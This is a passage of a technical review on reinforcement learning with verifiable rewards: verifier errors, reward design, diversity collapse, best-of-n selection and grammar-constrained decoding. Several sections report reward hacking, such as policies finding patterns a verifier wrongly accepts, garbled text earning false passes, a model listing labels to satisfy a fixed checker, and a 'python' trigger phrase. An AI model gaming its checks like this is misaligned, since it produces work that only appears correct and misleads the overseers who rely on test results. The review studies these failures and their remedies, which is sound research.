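Running two verifiers in sequence recovers many false fails for a modest increase in training time. A rule-based checker runs first, and a language model checks only the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%, with about a quarter more training time. *TinyV* (2025) describes a small model built for the second stage. Gupta and Joshi report that this model added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased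 the time per step by 6%, but they note that its false-pass rate is unknown.

That rate matters because a cascade accepts whatever either stage accepts, so the second stage can add false passes but can't remove them. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their second-stage verifier, which improved both its precision and its recall on a fixed set of answers. But during reinforcement training, the policy found patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted, and the best result fell to 55.6%. Things like garbled text easily produced false passes from verifiers that write out their reasoning, and less easily from verifiers that output only a verdict.

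Varying the test removes shortcuts that work on only one version of it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) uses puzzles in which a model must find a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with a fixed checker often listed the label of each example instead, and they passed because the checker tested only the labels. The remedy is to test the same output on a logically identical version of the puzzle as well, since only a real rule works on both versions. Training with this check eliminated the shortcut, though the check is really a better test replacing a badly chosen one. Hidden tests work on a similar principle, but only while they remain hidden.

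A developer can also look for defects before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the verifier, or feeding it many generated inputs to see where it fails. Audits by category, like Xin's, show which defect to fix first. Gupta and Joshi report that auditing 16 sampled programs per task predicted where the incomplete unit tests would give false passes, and that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those false passes.

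Detecting false passes, where a verifier accepts wrong answers, requires information from outside the training run. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that even the complete training record is not enough to tell whether a verifier makes them. The proof compares two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, so it produces the same record in both worlds, and a monitor that uses only this record cannot distinguish them. Suppose the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 30%. The reward has improved, but right answers have fallen from 45% of the total to 42%. Moya and colleagues therefore check whether some of the accepted answers are right and use the results to adjust each update. In their experiments, including one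 with a language model, this reduced false passes and increased right answers.

If the error rates are known, a developer can correct for them. With a false-pass rate f and a false-fail rate g, the corrected reward is

(r − f) / (1 − f − g)

With a false-pass rate of f = 0.1 and a false-fail rate of g = 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. The correction divides by J = 1 − f − g, which is small for a poor verifier, and this makes the corrected rewards very noisy. GRPO's advantage formula would also cancel the correction, so the methods that Gupta and Joshi review apply it after computing the advantages. They report gains of 1.2 to 6.7 points with real verifiers. A version that uses only the false-fail rate failed on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own errors, even with the true rates. Nobody has tested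 these corrections on false passes that a model can learn to trigger.

For those, Egashira and colleagues tried using an exact checker in some of the training steps. Using it in a tenth of the steps was enough to get training past most plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required it in half the steps. In most cases the model kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with right answers.

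## Learning from a signal with only two values

Even a verifier that makes no errors gives training nothing to work with if it returns the same verdict for every answer in a group, because every advantage is then zero. If the model passes with probability p and writes n answers to a prompt, the chance of such a unanimous group is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

| Pass rate | Unanimous groups of 8 | Unanimous groups of 64 |
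|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |

At a pass rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight answers contain only failures. When k of n answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of √((n − k)/k) and each failing answer has one of −√(k/(n − k)). A single pass among eight gets +2.65, the largest advantage possible in a group of that size, and the seven failures get −0.38 each. If the single pass is a verifier error, a group that should have had no effect pushes the model strongly towards a wrong answer.

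Verma's (2026) practitioner's guide, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run whose reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the base model could never do the task. The guide recommends logging the share of groups whose samples all pass or all fail, and counting the two kinds separately, because all-pass groups call for harder problems and all-fail groups for easier ones. A high share doesn't always mean the run is failing. When a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics, 70% of steps showed zero reward and Verma nearly stopped the run, although the model was learning steadily from the other steps.

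### Getting a signal on hard problems

The simplest remedy is to sample more answers. At a pass rate of 1%, a prompt needs 69 answers for an even chance of at least one pass and 299 for a 95% chance. This slows training, because generating answers is the slowest part of the loop. Sampling more also produces more fakes, and their expected share of the passing answers stays the same.

Another remedy is to start with easier problems. After the failed run, Verma switched to an easier task, added a curriculum that became harder over time, and checked before training that the answers in a group got different rewards. Starting with easier problems works because reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time. But if an easy problem has only a few plausible answers, a guess will often pass, and training then reinforces guessing.

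Partial credit makes unanimous groups rarer, since two failing answers can get different rewards. It also lets the model get reward without finishing the task. In Verma's example, an agent that gets points for every field it completes in a web form can learn to fill fields over and over and never submit the form. Giving the points only when the agent submits the form removes this incentive, but then an agent that never submits gets no credit, which is the original problem.

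Verma's compromise splits the reward into parts that apply under different conditions. Penalties for invalid or repeated actions always apply. The agent gets credit for progress only when a program confirms a real change, such as a field now holding the correct value. Rewards for efficiency apply only after success or confirmed progress. The developer can make this last condition lenient at first and strict once the agent sometimes succeeds.

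Verma's preference for continuous rewards is strongest when the proxy equals the goal. For example, when a model locates an object in an image, the reward is the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. The developer wants more overlap, so the model has little to exploit. A search agent rewarded for the words its answer shared with a reference answer did much worse. The reward varied enough to train on, but the agent made needless searches and its training eventually collapsed. When Verma used a weighted sum of several rewards instead, the agent used evidence better and searched more efficiently, but the share of exactly correct answers fell.

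The guide accepts yes/no rewards for tasks that are truly pass/fail, if the model already passes sometimes. These recommendations come from one practitioner's runs on a few GPUs, and few of them rest on controlled comparisons. The condition that the proxy equal the goal also mostly decides the question in advance, because a score then carries more information than a test. The difficult cases are those where the proxy only roughly matches the goal.

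### The probability of the reference answer as a reward

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gets a graded reward from data that would normally support only a right/wrong check. The model writes its reasoning and an answer. The training program then replaces that answer with the reference answer and computes the probability the model assigns to each token of the reference answer. The reward is the average of these probabilities, so reasoning that leads towards the right answer scores higher even if the model didn't quite reach it.

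They use a plain average of the token probabilities because a product is too sensitive to single tokens. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 have an average of 0.54, and raising the first to 0.05 changes the average only to 0.55. The cube root of the product, which corrects for length, would rise from 0.18 to 0.32. They also subtract the score that the reference answer gets without reasoning, so that an answer that is easy to guess gets little reward, and they limit the result to between 0 and 1. If the reference answer scores 0.80 after the reasoning and 0.30 without it, the reward is 0.50.

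Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify meaningless differences between graded rewards, so Yu and colleagues drop prompts whose rewards vary too little. The threshold follows the average spread during training. This largely restores the behavior of a yes/no reward, where prompts that are too easy or too hard have no effect.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 prompts from subjects other than mathematics. The probability reward raised its average over seven benchmarks from 40.9 to 53.6, compared with 52.6 for a rule-based yes/no reward and 52.0 for a method that uses a separately trained verifier. The advantage over the rule-based reward was 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 for Gemma 2 2B. Some of this advantage may have little to do with the number of values the reward can take. Rules often reject correct answers in free text, and the probability reward avoids many of these errors.

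The method has other weaknesses. The policy being trained is also the grader, so the reward for the same response can change during training. Averaging also gives credit for the predictable parts of an answer. If the reference is "12 metres per second", reasoning that establishes the units but not the number can still earn a moderate reward. The answer the model wrote also has no effect on the reward. If good reasoning ends in a wrong answer, the response still gets full credit, and the update makes the whole response more likely, including the wrong answer.

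### Hard, continuous and hybrid rewards on GSM8K

*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) compared a right/wrong reward with a continuous one on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The right/wrong reward, called "hard", gave 1 for a correct answer, plus a small bonus for the required format. The continuous reward depended on how close the number was to the right one, how predictable the text was to a language model, signs of reasoning such as step words and mathematical symbols, and whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. Two hybrids used one reward for the first 50 training steps, shifted gradually to the other over the next 100, and then used only the second.

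| Reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Hard | 40% |
| Continuous | 28% |
| Continuous, then hard | 33% |
| Hard, then continuous | 33% |

With the continuous reward, the model quickly learned to write predictable text, but its correctness hardly improved. The experiment was very small, with one 4-billion-parameter model, 200 training steps, one random seed and 100 test problems. The 12-problem gap between the hard and continuous rewards is a little under two standard errors, and the seven-problem gap between the hard reward and the hybrids is about one. According to the abstract, the hybrids trained more steadily than either pure reward, but by Sahoo's own measure the continuous reward was the steadiest.

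The continuous reward also measured different things from the hard one, so the result is stronger evidence about poor proxies than about graded rewards. It does fit Verma's rule, because the model could already solve some of these problems, and so had groups to learn from under the hard reward, while the proxies were far from the goal.

### Losing variety among correct answers

Once a model does pass regularly, training on a test can make its answers less varied. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, this is

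1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning with yes/no rewards often raises pass@1 and lowers pass@256, sometimes below the base model's. This can happen because the model stops using rare methods that once solved hard problems.

The ideal policy for a test keeps all the accepted texts in the base model's proportions, so the loss of variety must come from how real models approach that policy. Dymetman's explanation is that, at a small β, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety. A network can easily pass nearly every time by memorising one accepted text, because it only has to learn one token at each position, but it may be unable to represent the filtered model at all. A limited network trained to pass every time therefore tends to settle on a few texts. Dymetman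 calls this a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

A toy experiment shows the effect. Each text has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the test accepts a text if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible texts pass, and the base model produces a passing text 35% of the time. In the model being trained, the third token can depend only on the second, not the first.

| β | What the trained model writes |
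|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases, and many other texts |
| 0.2 | 000 in 63%, 111 in 20%, 222 in 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% |
| 0.01 | 000 in 99.6% |

At β = 0.2, the model gets around its limitation by copying each token to the next position. Six other accepted texts, which make up about 49% of the filtered model, have almost disappeared. Dymetman also looked for the policy closest to the filtered model under the same limitation, using the KL divergence that penalises missing texts. That policy kept far more variety but passed only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. In this example, much of the loss of variety is necessary for a high pass rate.

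But the limitation can't explain the final collapse onto 000. A policy that copies tokens and keeps 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions also passes every time, and it is closer to the base model than a policy that writes only 000. It scores higher on the objective at every β, but gradient ascent didn't reach it. Dymetman reports a similar collapse in a model that could represent the filtered model exactly, and finds that starting from the solution for a larger β substantially reduces the collapse. The path that training takes seems to matter as well as what the model can represent.

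### Rewarding coverage with an α-divergence

The KL divergence from the policy to the filtered model is infinite if the policy ever writes a rejected text, but it charges little for leaving out accepted ones. In the other direction, from the filtered model to the policy, it charges heavily for missing accepted texts and less for writing some rejected ones. Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of measures between the two, called α-divergences. At α = 0 the emphasis is on coverage, and as α approaches 1 it moves to passing. Their training method, α-DPG, rewards each answer with

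(p*(y) / π(y))^(1−α) − 1

where p* is the filtered model and π the current policy. They cap this value at 10 because training is otherwise unstable at low α.

| Answer | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Accepted, a quarter as common as in the filtered model | 3 | 1.83 | 0.001 |
| Accepted, equally common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted, four times as common | −0.75 | −0.65 | −0.001 |

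At low α, an accepted answer gets a much higher reward if the policy produces it too rarely than if it produces it too often. At α = 0.999, the reward is almost equal to the original yes/no score minus 1. The verifier returns only two values at every α, but at low α the reward takes many. The extra values measure how the policy differs from the filtered model, not the quality of the text.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 Lean problems and tested it on 200 others.

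| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% |

Training with GRPO and no KL penalty made many problems easier for the model but left it unable to solve others, and it solved 11 fewer problems than the base model within 256 attempts (pass@256). On one problem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical. α-DPG with α = 0.25 improved on the base model in both accuracy and coverage. But it solved only three more problems within 256 attempts than GRPO with a strong KL penalty, so a developer who mainly wants to keep variety could get most of the benefit by raising β, the weight of that penalty. α-DPG also offers a range of good compromises between accuracy and coverage, though the evidence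 comes from one model and one kind of task.

### Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization

Lochab and colleagues explain the loss without a limited network or a KL penalty. All accepted answers earn the same reward, but sampling favours the common ones. In a group of eight, an accepted answer with probability 0.4 appears 3.2 times on average and one with probability 0.1 appears 0.8 times. Each appearance gets the same advantage, so the common answer receives four times the total push. In their analysis, the expected change in the log of the ratio between two accepted answers is proportional to

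π(y₁) − π(y₂)

so the gap grows faster as it widens. An answer with probability 0.1% appears in fewer than one group in a hundred and is very unlikely to recover. In a small simulation where the correct answers started out equally likely, chance differences in sampling were enough for one of them to take over.

Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), gives rarer accepted answers a larger share of the push. If n sampled answers pass and answer i has probability πᵢ, its share is

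(1 − τ)/n + τ · (1/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πⱼ)

where τ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose two answers pass and one is four times as probable as the other. Plain GRPO gives each a share of 0.50. With τ = 0.5, the common answer gets 0.35 and the rare one 0.65. The total push towards accepted answers stays the same.

The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO: pass@1, pass@64 | UCPO: pass@1, pass@64 |
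|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8%, 74.8% | 39.7%, 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4%, 79.7% | 47.6%, 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1%, 68.4% | 33.9%, 73.2% |

UCPO consistently improved coverage, but accuracy fell by two points for the smallest model and by almost nothing for the others. An entropy bonus did nearly as well on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with a pass@64 of 83.1%, though its pass@1 was about a point lower.

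UCPO's ideal policy makes every accepted answer equally likely. The bound of ε/A₁ on the share of fakes then no longer holds, because it depends on accepted texts keeping the base model's proportions. A fake that the base model almost never writes would become as likely as the most natural solution. There are also far more strange texts that end in the right answer than sensible ones. The ideal seems reasonable if the answers are a short list of distinct methods, as Lochab and colleagues describe them in part of their analysis, but much less so if they are all possible texts. In practice, UCPO only reweights answers that the model has already sampled, so it stays far from this ideal.

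### Training too long on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, ask which updates cause the loss. If one of eight answers passes, the estimated pass rate is 1/8, which makes pass@256 almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers more alike. The estimate is rough, because a problem with a true pass rate of 1%, and so a pass@256 of about 92%, sometimes produces a success in eight attempts. Still, most of the possible gain is on problems where all eight attempts failed.

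In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 passes through a set of competition problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model solved 64.3% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16.0% at the start.

Chen and colleagues also trained only on problems where all eight answers failed. GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, so they gave each failing answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, and every update made the sampled wrong answers less likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, which challenges the view that this kind of training can only repeat what the base model could already do. During ordinary training, the model also learned to solve some problems that the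 base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

Bayesian Boundary Gating weights each problem by how much a higher pass rate would be expected to improve pass@k. With the paper's settings (k = 16), the weights are about 6.0, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for problems with zero, one, two and three successes in eight attempts, and the method skips the rest. On OlympiadBench, pass@1 rose from 28.5% to 37.1%, slightly below GRPO's 39.6%, and pass@256 stayed at 78.5%. The method also gives passing answers less weight than failing ones, so not all of the benefit comes from choosing problems. In a similar setup, simply stopping after five passes recovered much of the lost coverage.

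### Where the explanations differ

| Account | Main cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dymetman | A limited network under pressure to pass every time | Another divergence, or a larger β |
| Lochab and colleagues | Sampling favours answers that are already common | More weight on rare accepted answers |
| Chen and colleagues | Continued training on problems the model can already solve | Skip those problems, or stop early |

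These accounts are partly compatible. Sampling could cause the loss of variety, with overtraining determining when most of it happens. They differ more on whether a better network would help. If limited capacity were the whole cause, a network that could represent the filtered model would keep its variety. Dymetman's own experiment with such a network suggests otherwise, as does the loss of coverage in Chen and colleagues' run after accuracy had levelled off. So training dynamics probably cause much of the problem.

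The Lean results don't settle the question, because changing the divergence changes both the best policy for a limited network and the path towards it. Kruszewski and colleagues propose a future experiment to separate the two effects by raising α gradually during training. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at high α from the start, the path would matter.

### Direction early, exploitation late

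A score is most useful at the start of training, when a test rejects nearly everything but the score can still show which failures are closer to success. Later, the score continues to rank answers that already meet the requirement, which increasingly rewards the model for exploiting the grader's preferences. A test has less effect as the pass rate approaches 100%, because groups in which every answer gets the same result become common again and updates mostly stop.

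Optimising against a test can still eliminate alternative answers before then. In Chen and colleagues' run, the alternatives disappeared while the typical answer stayed about as good. Overoptimising a score tends instead to make the typical answer worse, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Losing the alternatives may not matter to someone who wants one correct answer, but it matters a lot to someone who samples hundreds of proofs in the hope that one works.

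Sahoo's continuous-then-hard schedule began with a score and switched to a test. It got worse results than the test alone, but it was tried on problems that the model could already sometimes solve, so the score had little to add. A better experiment would use problems with a pass rate well below 1% and switch when the share of all-fail groups drops, rather than at a fixed step. The score would also have to lead towards answers that pass. If the model has instead learned to write half-correct answers, they will all fail the test, and training will stall as it would have if it had started with the test.

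## Using a test or a score to select text without training

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use the test or the score to choose among its outputs. With a test, this can produce exactly the distribution that training only approximates. It shifts computation from training to use, because the model may have to generate many texts for each one it returns.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws texts from the base model until one passes the test, and returns that text. To return an accepted text y on draw k, the model must first fail k − 1 times and then write y. Adding up these chances over all k gives

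a(y) · (1 + (1 − A₁) + (1 − A₁)² + …) = a(y) / A₁

which is the filtered model. The bound of ε/A₁ on the share of fakes therefore holds for the texts that users receive, and not just for an ideal policy.

Getting one accepted text takes 1/A₁ draws on average, as Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. A pass rate of 1% therefore means 100 draws on average. In practice, a developer sets a limit of n draws and picks at random among those that pass. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − A₁)ⁿ, as with pass@k. At a pass rate of 10%, this is 65% for 10 draws and 99.5% for 50. Extra draws make a pass more likely but don't make the selection favor some accepted texts over others.

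### Best-of-n with a score

Best-of-n draws n texts and returns the one with the highest score. No text can become more than n times as common as in the base model, because it has to appear among the n draws. The KL divergence from the base model is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Many papers had treated this formula as the exact value until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample amounts to a yes/no test. The model has two equally likely outputs, one scored 1 and the other 0, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. For a test in general, the limit is −ln A₁. The formula is nearly exact if every text has a different score and the model rarely writes the same text twice.

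This makes best-of-n prone to returning texts that the score wrongly rates highly, even when such texts are rare. Suppose one text in 1,000 wrongly gets a top score. Best-of-10 returns such a text about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10%, and best-of-1,000 about 63%. If a test with a pass rate of 20% wrongly accepts the same texts, they make up 0.5% of the accepted texts for any n. Increasing n from 10 to 1,000 also gains little, because Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n beats an ordinary draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, a limit that rises only from 91% to 99.9%.

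*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an exact example with five possible outputs. The best output has a true reward of 0.9 and a score of 0.80, and the base model writes it 16% of the time. Two rarer outputs, at 3.5% and 0.5%, have true rewards of 0.4 and 0.1 but scores of 0.92 and 1.00. The table compares best-of-n with a test made by applying a threshold of 0.8 to the same flawed score. In the test's column, the system returns one of the failing texts if nothing passes.

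| Draws | True reward, highest score | True reward, random choice among passing texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The true reward from best-of-n peaks at eight draws. With more draws, best-of-n increasingly selects the rarest and most overrated output. The test accepts all three high-scoring outputs, but the good one makes up most of the accepted samples. If the cutoff were 0.9, only the two overrated outputs would pass, and the true reward would approach 0.36.

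A test also doesn't help much if the error is common. In Wahi's second example, the score overrates the output that the base model writes half the time. Best-of-n then gets worse from the start, and a cut at 0.8 gives a true reward of about 0.22, which is also worse than no selection.

### Measured hacking under best-of-n

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B write up to 512 answers per question, used an open reward model to select one, and counted how often the selected answer was correct.

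| Benchmark | Best result at any n | n = 512 | n = 512, score minus penalty | n = 512, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The last two columns show their remedy, which penalises unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on the model's ordinary answers to GSM8K questions. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unusual, so they subtracted the error from the score. This removed the decline on GSM8K but only part of the decline on the other two benchmarks. There, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the score worked better than using both, so the score seems to have made selection worse.

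In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, as n grows, the average true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once. A developer who can measure true quality on a sample of texts can therefore search for the best n.

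A softer rule than best-of-n picks one of the n texts at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ · score). In one experiment, where the score was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 texts, this rule with a well-chosen λ achieved a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n once n reached about 50. But choosing λ requires measurements of the true reward, which developers using a learned score usually lack.

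### Selecting with an imperfect test

Errors in the test also limit what selection can achieve. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes an experiment with 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions.

| How the answer is chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 20.9% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Most common answer, no verifier | 45.5% |
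| Verifier with 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Check of the format only | 21.3% |

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* finds that a format check measures a real property of the response, but one almost unrelated to whether the answer is right. The check was no more useful than a coin flip. Taking the most common answer beat a verifier that was right 70% of the time.

Unlike a score with rare errors, a faulty test does not make the returned answers worse as n grows. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, and the test accepts right answers at a rate τ and wrong ones at a rate f. The chance of returning a right answer is

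τp / (τp + f(1 − p)) × (1 − (1 − τp − f(1 − p))ⁿ)

The first factor doesn't depend on n, and the second rises towards 1. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) concludes that sampling with a small budget works as if the verifier were perfect, while success with a large budget hits a ceiling. With p and f both at 1% and τ at 100%, 10 draws succeed 9.2% of the time, against 9.6% with a perfect verifier. With 300 draws, the success rate is 50%, against 95% with a perfect verifier.

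*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that the more draws a model needs before its first pass, the more likely that pass is to be false. The ceiling on accuracy is therefore lowest on the problems that need the most draws. Stopping after a fixed number of draws saves computation and avoids the least reliable passes.

### Grammar-constrained decoding

Rejection sampling finishes each text before testing it, even if the first word already made failure certain. Some tests can avoid this waste by checking unfinished text. One example is testing whether a text belongs to a formal language, which is a set of strings that a grammar defines exactly, such as all valid SQL queries. A parser can decide whether a text belongs to the set and, for many grammars, whether an unfinished text can still become a member. Grammar-constrained decoding uses this check at every step to mask tokens, which means giving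 zero probability to each token after which no valid completion exists and rescaling the rest. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that the main practical difficulty is matching a model's tokens to the grammar's units, since one token may cover half a keyword or several symbols.

Masking guarantees the form but distorts the distribution. Suppose the first token is A or B, and the model is much less likely to finish validly after A:

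| First token | Base model | Chance of a valid ending | Masking | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

A and B can both begin a valid text, so masking doesn't change their probabilities, and the output starts with A 90% of the time. The base model writes a valid text starting with A 0.9% of the time (0.90 × 0.01) and one starting with B 9% of the time, so only 9% of its valid texts start with A.

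The bound on fakes doesn't hold for masking here either. The pass rate is 9.9%, so filtering can make a text at most about 10 times as common. Masking makes valid texts that start with A 100 times as common, so if those texts are fakes, their share of the output rises from 0.9% to 90%.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a grammar can change the meaning of generated text. The model's most likely next words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar allows neither. Among the allowed words, "real" is slightly more likely than the others, so the model chooses it. The only continuation it then finds produces "real disaster", when the correct output was "major success".

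### Correcting the distortion

The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would produce a valid text if it continued freely from there. In the example this gives 0.90 × 0.01 for A and 0.10 × 0.90 for B, which rescale to 0.09 and 0.91. For a real model, computing that chance would mean checking every possible continuation and adding up the probabilities of the valid ones, so all practical methods estimate it.

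Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding in 2024 with an algorithm called ASAp, which records every invalid text the model has produced and removes that text's probability from later draws. Its sampling is exact in the limit, but *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that it becomes slow when there are many different errors to discover. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging.

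Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, instead learn the correction in advance. They draw 1,000 unconstrained texts for a grammar and fit a small model that predicts, from the parser's current state and the next token, whether the text will end up valid. On 14 grammars for a program-synthesis task, the average KL divergence from the filtered model was 0.16 with masking and 0.04 with the simplest full version of their method, which was also slightly faster than masking. ASAp, limited to 100 samples per grammar, did worse than masking, at 0.35. Results on four database queries were mixed, and masking was best on one.

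Sequential Monte Carlo, which Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) applied to language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, writes several texts in parallel. Each unfinished text is called a particle. In the version that Loula and colleagues use, the program repeats three steps:

1. It extends each particle by one token, with masking.
2. It multiplies the particle's weight by the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens before rescaling.
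3. It replaces the particles with a random sample of themselves, drawn in proportion to their weights, so unpromising texts disappear and promising ones continue in several copies.

With 10 particles in the example, about nine start with A and one with B. If the next token completes the text, each A particle gets a weight of 0.01 and the B particle gets 0.90. The B particle then has 91% of the total weight (0.90 of 0.99), which matches the probability of B in the filtered model. But in 35% of runs no particle starts with B, and reweighting cannot add one. The number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the filtered model and the masked one.

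The second step can also include tests that are too slow to run on every possible next token, such as executing the code written so far.

### Effects on the quality of the text

Loula and colleagues tested these methods on four tasks with 10 particles. Masking alone raised accuracy on database queries from 53% to 56%. Reweighting the finished texts to correct the distortion from masking raised it to 60%, and the full method, which also checked that each column belonged to the right table, raised it to 62%. On a planning task, masking raised accuracy only from 6% to 9%, while the full method raised it to 42%. Correcting the distortion helped somewhat, but the extra checks and the resampling contributed more on most tasks.

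*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) used yes/no tests to make a chatbot practise particular constructions with language learners, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in -ing. A short program parses the finished sentence, and a check that takes less compute guides the unfinished one. With eight particles, a model with 0.5 billion parameters used the target construction 98% of the time, up from 58%. The best earlier result was 96%, from a model 140 times larger. Rejection sampling showed similar trends, so part of the gain probably came from drawing more texts.

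In a harder version with up to six constructions at once, going from one particle to 32 raised the average success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 49% to 78%. A judge's ratings of the replies fell only slightly, for example from 4.20 to 4.02 for relevance. But with 32 particles in the simpler experiment, the model wrote 60 words per minute, slower than learners' estimated reading speed of 70 to 90.

A required format may also interfere with reasoning. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a model reviewed and corrected its own answers, and accuracy fell from 50% to 38% when masking forced the review into a fixed structure. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that, at least in small models, a rigid format can leave no room for intermediate steps, so the model gives a wrong answer in a valid format.

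Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, dispute that masking itself causes the loss. Across eleven open models, they found that most of the apparent loss came from comparing prompts and output formats that weren't equivalent. Constraints that ruled out invalid answers made results more reliable, and some constraints on the reasoning itself improved accuracy. These findings are compatible if the harm comes from asking for a bare answer in fixed fields, since a format with space for working avoids it. The study's explanation is more convincing because it covers many more models than the self-review experiment and separates the causes.

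### What selection can guarantee

Masking guarantees that a finished text belongs to the formal language, provided the model finishes before it reaches its length limit. Rejection sampling can enforce any test that a verifier can run on a complete text, including a judge's verdict on meaning, but it may return nothing. Both methods guarantee only that the verifier accepted the text. For syntax, this is almost the same as the text being valid, because a correct parser determines whether a text is valid. For meaning, the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurate the verifier is.

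For database queries, the grammar used by Loula and colleagues ensures that a query is valid SQL and that each column it names exists in some table. Their extra check ensures that the column exists in the table being queried. Neither check compares the query with the user's question, and the full method was still only 62% accurate.

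## Watching for violations during and after training

Someone who oversees a model often has little to go on except test results or scores. A pass rate is easy to interpret, since 97% means that 97 of every 100 texts met the stated requirement. An average score of 7.2 has no such plain meaning, and even changes in the average over time are ambiguous.

### What a pass rate and a score curve show

A pass rate becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. DeepSeek-R1 used 512 answers per step, so a 99% pass rate would mean about five failures, and chance alone can easily make that three in one step and seven in the next. A pass rate also doesn't measure changes among the texts that pass. In the OLMo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, constraint satisfaction rose while the answers got worse, so the pass rate alone would have suggested improvement.

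A score usually keeps moving, but a rise can have two causes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

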